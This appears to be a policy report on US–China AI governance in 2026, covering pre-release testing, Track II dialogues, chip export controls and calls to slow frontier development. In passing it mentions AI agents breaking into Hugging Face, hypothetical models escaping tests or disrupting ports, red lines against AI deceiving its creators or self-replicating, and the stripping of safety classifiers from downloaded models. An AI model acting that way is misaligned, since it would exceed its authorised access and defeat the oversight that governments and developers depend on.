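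A self-interested government may skip a worthwhile safety test if part of the damage from an accident would fall on other countries. Suppose an accident would do 100 units of damage, and a test that costs 3 units cuts its probability from 8% to 3%. The test prevents an expected 5 units of damage. If 80% of the damage would fall at home, the government saves 4 units by spending 3, so it runs the test. If half would fall on its rival, the government saves only 2.5 units and skips the test. If both countries face this second choice, an agreement to test would help them both, since each would spend 3 units and avoid 5, half through its own test and half through its rival's.

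A government must also believe in a danger before it will act to prevent it. Issue 24 of *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that a large state-affiliated Chinese think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Chinese officials seem to have grown more worried since. In September 2026 the newsletter reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

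### American and Chinese measures compared

American developers have for some time let the government test their models before release. CAISI has voluntary agreements with them to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have submitted models (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

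Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing.

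Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes it as involuntary licensing. Both are right about the effect, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product will treat a government request as an order.

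China has more binding rules, but most of them address other dangers. A company that offers generative AI to the public must file its algorithm with the central internet regulator and its service with the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). Regulators still look mainly for politically unacceptable content, not catastrophic misuse or loss of control, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of conversations around China's main AI conference. Rules on AI companions that took effect in July ban virtual partners for minors (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

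China addresses frontier AI dangers mostly in documents that companies don't have to follow. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is not binding but could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. A third version followed in September 2026. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, invites companies to register for safety evaluations (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

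| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing before release** | Voluntary in law, but hard to refuse | Binding for public generative AI services, mainly on content. Voluntary for frontier dangers |
| **Company safety frameworks** | Binding on the largest developers under California law, though they write their own | Voluntary |
| **Incident reporting** | Binding in California, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Binding for serious cyber incidents, within one hour for critical infrastructure and four for most others |
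| **Protection of model weights** | Developers must describe their precautions under California law. No general federal standard | Many leading developers publish their weights |
| **Limits on help with biological or cyberattacks** | Companies' own filters and voluntary tests. Criminal law binds users | Companies' own filters and non-binding guidance. Criminal law binds users |

A safety framework is a company's written plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release and what to do about it. The California law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow one, but lets them decide most of the details. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five big American developers had published fuller frameworks, though some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Even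 the California requirements may not last, because an order Trump signed in December 2025 seeks to override state AI laws.

Chinese companies have promised less and have a poor record of keeping their promises. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of those that signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them by the following summer, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. DeepSeek did not join a second round of domestic pledges. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory did better, publishing a plan for managing frontier risks and the results of its own tests.

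China's reporting deadlines would suit the new AI incident channel better than California's. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes them as part of a wider tightening of cyber rules. If an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese port, the port would have to alert officials within hours. A Californian developer might have two weeks, and would report to a state emergency office rather than the White House. But the Chinese rules cover cyber incidents in general, so a laboratory might not have to report a model that escaped from a test without damaging anything.

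### Hidden restraint and uneven costs

One country's caution reassures the other only if the other can see it. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but kept it secret (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Chinese officials could see that OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6, but not which tests the model had passed, and they could not rule out that the delay was a political favour or punishment.

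Secrecy can also make both countries less careful. Chris Meserole, who helped start an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that both sides have an incentive to rush if each believes the other doesn't understand how AI systems fail and is neglecting safeguards. The White House could easily reduce this danger by publishing an outline of its tests while keeping the questions secret.

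The more careful country may also lose more. A thirty-day review before release takes up a large part of a lead that may be only three months. But the review delays sales, not research, because the developer can keep working on its next model. The loss is therefore mostly commercial, as customers who can't get the American model turn to a Chinese one. A limit on training would be a much greater strategic sacrifice, and a country is unlikely to adopt one out of self-interest alone.

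Several Chinese developers told Asia Society that American chip restrictions leave their laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, so the laboratories might well use extra chips for other work.

### Models that cross borders

Downloadable models are the biggest gap in parallel measures. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, Anthropic won the government's acceptance of Fable 5 by demonstrating its classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The classifiers work because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. Someone who downloads a model can leave out the classifiers and train the model to stop refusing requests. Lawfare cites research from May 2026 showing that users can do this quickly and easily.

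An American filter therefore gives protection only until someone publishes an equally capable model, which may not take long. At least seven Chinese developers release powerful models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI. A joint American and British evaluation found that one of these models, Kimi K3, was roughly as capable as the best American models of six months earlier (Lawfare). Six months is still useful if software companies use the time to fix the flaws that the American model can find.

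China's own rules don't protect it either, because a criminal anywhere can use a Chinese model against a Chinese bank. Beijing therefore has a selfish reason to act, and has begun to. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, even by barring public release (CNAS (2026)). Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that officials may set stricter rules for riskier models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot has restricted Kimi's help with cyberattacks. When Beijing brought forward export controls on AI in the autumn, Concordia AI concluded that they would not end open-weight releases.

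Self-interest may eventually close much of this gap, but nobody can take back model weights that people have already downloaded. Beijing also has to balance the danger against the foreign users and influence that free models bring.

### Whether the race weakens domestic rules

Trump was due to sign a stronger version of the June order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). The worry was that the order could make the United States less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

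In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this reasoning, in which governments give up safety rules because they fear losing the race. He says it makes sense only if a faster country gains a lasting lead, if rules seriously slow innovation, and if the extra speed improves national security more than the missing safeguards harm it. He rejects all three, arguing that rivals catch up within months, that well-designed rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated models give criminals and hostile governments better weapons.

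Supporters of light regulation answer that safety depends on who is ahead. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". If Chinese laboratories took the lead, American rules would no longer govern the most powerful models, and the Communist Party would have more say over how those models behaved. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's idea of safety is in some ways unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A larger American lead would also leave more time for testing before China caught up.

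That last point is sound in theory, but a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses part of it to work on safety. Those who treat every lost month as a danger have trouble explaining when the leader would do that. Abiri is also right that the lead has not lasted long, though the percentage scores he relies on understate the lead. His claim that rules help innovation is weaker, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. Sheehan notes that China's AI rules did not dramatically slow its companies, but those rules were mostly about content and consumers, so we can't infer from them how much mandatory testing for dangerous abilities would burden companies.

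Events in 2026 suggest that racing weakens rules against speculative dangers more than rules against demonstrated ones. Fear of China helped defeat the May draft. Yet after Anthropic revealed how well Mythos could hack, an administration that had promised not to burden AI companies took two of the country's best models off the market. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, had already noted that the administration kept some government work on cybersecurity and on making AI do what its developers intend, while rolling back other AI governance. Parallel measures therefore tend to come late, after a frightening demonstration or an accident.

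### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Unofficial talks can spread knowledge of a danger before it causes an accident. Diplomats call them Track II talks, and official ones Track I. The participants are usually scholars, former officials and people from industry, who can discuss ideas their governments are not ready to propose.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began the longest-running series of talks on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The two teams met privately in third countries and at first published nothing. Early on, they exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought the memos were among the most useful things the teams did, because neither side could go on assuming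 the other was ignorant of the dangers.

Participants in the unofficial talks also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, an American expert on war games, wrote scenarios about accidents without revealing which country had caused them, so that nobody had to defend their own government. In some games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Each side also wrote scenarios, and its choices showed the other side what it feared most.

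The dialogue's main publication was a glossary, which began to appear in 2024. The two teams compared the definitions each government already used for terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", so that a negotiator could see where the same word meant different things. They did not try to negotiate shared definitions.

By spring 2024 the participants had also agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima that November. Kahl, who led the American team, presented their statement as an endorsement of the dialogue's work. The order of events fits his account but doesn't prove it. Washington had already made a broader promise in 2022, so the talks may have influenced Beijing more than Washington, but no public record shows that Chinese officials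 relied on them.

Other evidence suggests the dialogue's influence was limited. The official AI talks in Geneva went badly, even though they followed more than four years of these meetings. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass calls the official talks "shambolic" because the two governments had not prepared and arrived with different expectations. Experts can give officials ideas and vocabulary, but officials still have to settle the agenda themselves.

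### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere to discuss extreme risks. According to IDAIS, the scientists met in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power and deceiving its creators.

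IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, asked governments to support AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and fund research into verification. Developers would have to show their own national authorities that a model would not cross the red lines. Countries could later enforce common standards by denying market access to those that ignored them, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Each government could begin domestically, so much of the plan would work as parallel national measures.

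China set up a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes in early 2025, as Werbach notes, a few months after the Venice statement. That is weak evidence that the statement influenced Beijing, which could have been following Britain and the United States, since both had announced their institutes in 2023. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have written the red lines into law. The scientists have more clearly shown that prominent Chinese and Western researchers can agree in public on what to fear, which makes it harder for either government to dismiss loss of control as the other's propaganda.

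### Whether Chinese participants can speak freely

Critics of these talks object that the Chinese participants depend on a state that punishes dissent. China Media Project warns that the Party's political goals seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. A Chinese professor may privately think China's military is taking reckless risks with AI, but would be unwise to say so to former American officials. Americans could then mistake a cautious repetition of official policy for an independent opinion.

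Neither side's participants in the unofficial talks can commit their government. R. David Edelman, one of the American participants, regards this as an advantage because governments keep "total deniability" and can let experts explore an idea, then drop it without consequence. For the same reason, an agreement between experts is not evidence that either government will keep it.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, partly confirms the first complaint. Xiao, a Tsinghua scholar who has taken part in the Brookings talks since they began, writes that experts need places where they can disagree without political or professional consequences, and that researchers should not have to worry that attending will affect their future travel. Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet. Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries,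 though neither would protect Chinese scientists from consequences at home.

These limits make the talks a poor guide to China's secret military plans, but the limits matter less for technical questions. A Chinese engineer can usually explain, without criticising the Party, how to test whether a model will deceive its operators, and an American can run the same test to see whether the method works.

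## Chip controls and their effect on the guardrails

The guardrails have to work during a continuing dispute over chips. The US government is trying to keep China from getting the chips needed to build the most powerful AI systems, while experts from both countries discuss how to keep AI safe. Chinese officials objected to these restrictions at the Geneva talks on AI in 2024, and in November 2026 they threatened countermeasures over the newest restriction.

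### How the controls work

A company that wants to export a controlled product needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which means it will almost certainly refuse them.

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips usually run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so a chip's TPP is roughly the same at either length.

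Washington also controls the tools for making chips, since China could otherwise make equivalent chips itself. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened these controls in December 2024. The United States claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so the rules reach chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Japan and the Netherlands also make essential tools. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, they joined the effort unwillingly and still resist parts of it.

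Until late 2026, rented computing power was a large gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. No chip entered China, so the company did not need an export licence.

### From "small yard, high fence" to the H200

In September 2022 Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October BIS restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and of equipment for making them. BIS revised these restrictions in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Sullivan called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and ordinary trade in everything else.

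The controls have since expanded. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China to stay within the 2022 limits, and BIS changed the limits in 2023 to cover them. Nvidia then designed the still weaker H20, which the Trump administration blocked in April 2025 and allowed again that summer. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set licensing rules for most of the world and a control on the weights of some closed models. Trump's officials said in May that they would not enforce it.

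In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test a sample of the chips. The buyer has to prevent unauthorised users from accessing the chips. Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number that customers in the United States have received.

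Beijing then held up the purchases. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes a debate between Chinese officials who wanted the computing power and others who feared dependence on American technology. In July Beijing told leading companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

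American officials disagreed about how fast to move. Three unnamed people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 exports (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Yet Kessler told Congress in July that exports were still "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 of the chips that summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

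### The rule on remote access

BIS announced a rule restricting overseas rental of advanced chips on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia. It took effect on the 19th, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Data centres networked to work as one count together.

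Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. Going by Epoch AI's estimates, that many chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed would take a little over five months to repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking, and more than 50 years to repeat that of Grok 4. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use and the slow training of a model of 2025 quality, but not training at the frontier.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS considers diversion to China more likely there. The exceptions cover American-headquartered companies and the recommendation systems of online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could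 face import restrictions.

Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule for BIS, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent therefore leads both the AI Dialogue with China and a department that helped write the restriction. This lets one person keep the two from conflicting, but it also makes it easier to bargain one against the other.

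The week before, Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If so, the wish to protect the talks weakened enforcement of the controls.

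### Rare earths and the truce

China's best means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets for cars, missiles and factory machinery. The metals are fairly common, but China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for several of them. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it ran short of magnets.

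On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, China greatly widened its rare-earth controls. It claimed authority over products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value, a method similar to the one Washington uses for chips. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After he and Xi met at Busan on 30 October, each side suspended its autumn measure for a year, but China's April rare-earth controls remained in force.

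The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027 and said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China said the extension created a stable environment for cooperation (The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026)). On 9 November it extended its own waivers (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)).

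The rule on remote access came a week later. China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion that broke the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). But the ministry then extended a separate suspension of its restrictions on gallium, germanium and other minerals to 27 January (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)). Short extensions suit Beijing because it can see how Washington enforces the rule before deciding whether to renew the suspension.

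### Managed competition or containment

To tell whether an export control serves managed competition or containment, it helps to ask what the government says it wants, how much the control covers, and whether the rival could do anything to have it lifted. The last question matters most, because a rival that can't get the control lifted by changing its behaviour has a reason only to find a way around it.

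| | Controls of October 2022 | H200 licensing, January 2026 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated aim** | Limit military uses, with as large a lead as possible | Keep American technological superiority while allowing some sales | Stop Chinese companies from getting around existing limits |
| **Breadth** | The best AI chips and the tools to make them, for civilian and military buyers | Chips of about one generation, up to half the American volume | Large-scale rental by any Chinese company, with an exception for recommendation systems |
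| **Could China satisfy the conditions?** | No | Partly. A buyer can secure its data centre but can't increase American supply | A supplier can apply for a licence, but Beijing can do nothing to end the requirement |
| **Closer to** | Containment | Managed competition | Containment |

The United States is trying to contain one Chinese industry while it manages the rest of the relationship. It still buys Chinese goods, sells China soybeans and holds summits. But no promise from Beijing about Taiwan, nuclear weapons or AI safety would entitle a Chinese company to Nvidia's best chips.

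Supporters of the controls can reply that AI chips are useful for almost anything, so no narrower rule would keep them from the Chinese military. But the Cairo Review essay argues that China's leading developers are civilian companies with few or no military links, and that no army would put sensitive data on a foreign cloud. The point about foreign clouds is persuasive, but the companies' civilian status is less reassuring because many of them publish their models' weights, which the Chinese army can download as easily as anyone else.

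### Effects on Chinese developers

The controls leave Chinese developers short of computing power. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026, days after releasing Kimi K3, because it couldn't meet demand. Sudden success would strain any young company, but Moonshot could not simply order more of the best chips. Analysts in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said that Beijing let companies buy H200s as temporary relief for training, without giving up its goal of self-sufficiency.

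Even Kessler's "trivial" exports matter to a developer as efficient as Moonshot. Ten thousand H200s, the number each of the two buyers received, could repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking in about 12 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, but would need about four years to match Grok 4's training. A modest shipment can therefore support a lot of good research without closing the gap in scale.

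Smuggling has probably supplied more chips than the legal H200 trade, though its scale is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Enforcement is slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and two years later ABC News still described a criminal inquiry with no stated result.

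American policy has also helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. The Chinese firms' share of their domestic market has risen sharply, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, thinks the H200 came too late to win that market back. But the rise is partly Beijing's doing, since it limited purchases of the H200 after Washington had approved them. A larger share of a market with few imports also doesn't mean that chips are plentiful. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. The restrictions on chipmaking tools are probably the main reason Huawei's output was so low.

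Any effect of the controls on the pace of Chinese model releases is harder to find. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier since the controls began in October 2022. They might have caught up completely with more chips, but nobody can test that. The controls also had less time to work than their start date suggests, because Chinese companies could legally buy weakened Nvidia chips for much of that period and rent better ones throughout.

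That makes 2027 a better test of the controls. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers under pressure as the US government restricts rented chips and American AI companies crack down on the copying of their models. If Chinese laboratories still keep pace a year after the February rental deadline, the case for the controls will be much weaker.

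### Whether a lead makes war less likely

The main argument for the controls is that a longer lead gives American laboratories more time for safety tests. A lead should also strengthen deterrence, because Chinese commanders will be less sure of a quick victory over Taiwan if American forces have better AI for planning and cyber defence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power, according to The Cairo Review.

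Some supporters of chip controls hope to gain more than time. The Cairo Review quotes the idea of isolating adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". On this view, pressure makes a later agreement possible.

Critics think the pressure is more likely to cause a war. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing might be provoked to move against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were about to build superhuman AI with chips from the island. Export controls could strengthen this motive for preventive attack by making China's inferiority look permanent. They could also reduce what China would lose by attacking. A war would destroy China's supply of AI chips if it relied on TSMC, but if it were already cut off from them, it would lose less than the United States. In DigiChina's forum, Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS pointed out that H200 sales would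 tie Chinese AI to supply chains running through Taiwan, which might make Beijing more reluctant to accept the chips.

Critics also expect the controls to ruin safety talks, but the record gives some evidence against this. Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, five weeks after the first big package of controls. When Beijing refused military contact or suspended nuclear talks over the next two years, it did so in protest over Taiwan or the balloon. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that Washington was preparing the rule on rented chips. China agreed to the AI Dialogue a month later. The rule itself did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, where Ng reported that Xi said relations had remained generally stable.

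Talks advanced while Washington tightened some chip controls, partly because it was loosening others. Beijing was gaining access to the H200 and keeping tariffs down, so it had something to lose by walking out. The rule may also be why the AI Dialogue apparently held no formal session in November, though neither government has said so.

The crisis of October 2025 shows that a control can still do serious damage. The blacklist extension that set it off came as a surprise during trade negotiations, while the press had reported the plan for the remote-access rule three months in advance. Two cases can't prove that surprise made the difference, but it is a plausible explanation, and an easy precaution would be for Washington to tell Beijing about a new control before announcing it. The Board of Trade that the two countries set up in 2026 might be a suitable place to do this. The sociologist Junmin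 Wang, also writing for DigiChina, sees preventing "surprise attacks" as one of the board's purposes.

The same record provides almost no evidence about the fear of permanent inferiority, because Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones and their government has had little reason to despair. The controls have been fairly safe partly because they leaked, which is awkward for their supporters. If the rental rule works and the gap grows from months to years, the United States will have more time to work on safety, but China will also have more reason to be afraid.

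Washington could reduce that fear by raising the performance limit on chips sold to China as American chips improve. The H200 rule fixes the limit at a TPP of 21,000, which will fall further behind the best American chips every year. If BIS instead promised to allow chips two generations behind the best, American companies would keep their lead, but Chinese companies would have growing computing power and something to lose in a war. Sullivan rejected a fixed lead of this kind in 2022 because he wanted the largest one possible, which was reasonable for winning a race but a poor way to reassure a nuclear-armed rival.

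### Trading chips for safety commitments

Beijing wants chips and Washington wants safer Chinese AI, so some people would like to trade one for the other. The idea appeals to them because chips give the United States something to offer. Deliveries can be made in stages, so Washington could stop them if China broke its word, and buyers would have to keep records at their data centres.

Sheehan's objection that a government will test its models badly if it does so only as a concession applies here. The exchange would also be lopsided, because American inspectors could not easily tell whether a Chinese laboratory had really tested its models, while the chips would keep working for years after a broken promise. Beijing restricts its own companies' purchases of the H200 to protect Huawei, which suggests that it values American chips less than Americans assume. It is therefore unlikely to make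 large concessions for the right to buy more.

Beijing also has its own reasons to want some safety measures. Lee thinks Anthropic's Mythos model changed Chinese officials' minds, because they realised that American companies could develop powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, wants Washington to consider helping China use such models for defence. That would be a better offer than chips in one respect, since repairing a flaw in a Chinese power grid does not help anyone train a larger model. But attackers can also use these models to find flaws, so sharing the repairs would be safer than sharing the models.

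A more modest exchange could work through the licences themselves. The January rule already requires a Chinese buyer to secure its data centre and screen its users. BIS could add a duty to report to both governments any AI system that escapes from those chips. A company could satisfy that condition without a concession from Beijing, and the AI incident channel would gain a badly needed source of information. Washington should leave the channel itself out of any such bargain, because it needs to hear about an escaped Chinese model even when it has refused every licence.

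## Limited agreements or a comprehensive settlement

The United States and China have so far made only narrow agreements on AI. They have promised to talk, to warn each other about accidents and to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, but neither has accepted a limit on how powerful its AI may become. Some experts think small agreements are the best the two countries can do. Others think that small agreements don't address the greatest danger, an AI system that nobody can control, and that only a comprehensive treaty could prevent it.

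### Several small agreements

In *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (Project Syndicate, 2024), the Yale legal scholar Karman Lucero recommended "multiple, targeted bargains" because he thought the subject too broad, and the two governments' aims too different, for any single treaty. The official AI talks in Geneva had just gone badly. American officials saw AI as a set of specific dangers and wanted to discuss only those. Chinese officials saw the talks as part of the wider relationship and would not separate AI's risks from American export controls. The risks seemed distant to many Chinese experts, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies.

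An agreement that covers many issues can fail because of any one of them. Suppose two governments are negotiating over five issues and have an 80% chance of settling each. If a single agreement must settle all five, their chance of success is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If they negotiate five separate agreements, they can expect to reach four on average. This calculation assumes that the issues don't affect one another, but in practice a large agreement lets each side concede on one issue to gain on another. However, neither government seems eager to make the most obvious trade, American chips for Chinese safety commitments.

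Governments also have less reason to break a small agreement. A government that hid an accident from the AI incident channel would mostly avoid embarrassment, while one that secretly broke a limit on training might overtake its rival. Small agreements therefore need less inspection, and breaches can also be easier to notice. If an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese port and Washington sent no alert, Beijing would still know about the disruption, but it would have no such sign of a forbidden training run in Texas.

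Lucero's example of a successful small agreement was the one on fentanyl. Biden raised the drug with Xi in 2023, and after the two leaders agreed to act, the two countries' law-enforcement agencies began sharing intelligence and China moved against factories. But China had suspended cooperation on drugs in 2022 to protest Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which shows that a dispute over something else can disrupt even limited cooperation.

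A student prize essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), argues that the two governments should move quickly because they still have few companies to deal with. It counts about two dozen frontier laboratories in both countries, compared with tens of thousands of exporters in the trade war. It recommends a notification channel and common ways of measuring dangerous abilities, which American and Chinese engineers could draft in an international standards committee where they already work together. It also proposes three red lines: AI should not improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on its own.

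An agreement on common measurements would be small in every sense. The red line on self-improvement could be written in one sentence, but it would need a great deal of inspection. A government that secretly let AI improve itself might gain more than from any other violation, and tests of the finished model might not reveal how its developers had made it.

### Calls to slow the frontier

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking for more than small agreements. In late July over 1,200 employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*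 that the signers wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the labs turned to the government. Company leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but no company could slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals.

Executives became more outspoken after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with an employee's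 access, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the speed of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

A useful slowdown would last a year or two, much longer than the American lead of a few months, so it would put Chinese companies in front unless they slowed down too or a lack of chips held them back. Amodei would like both, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* asks Washington to work with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

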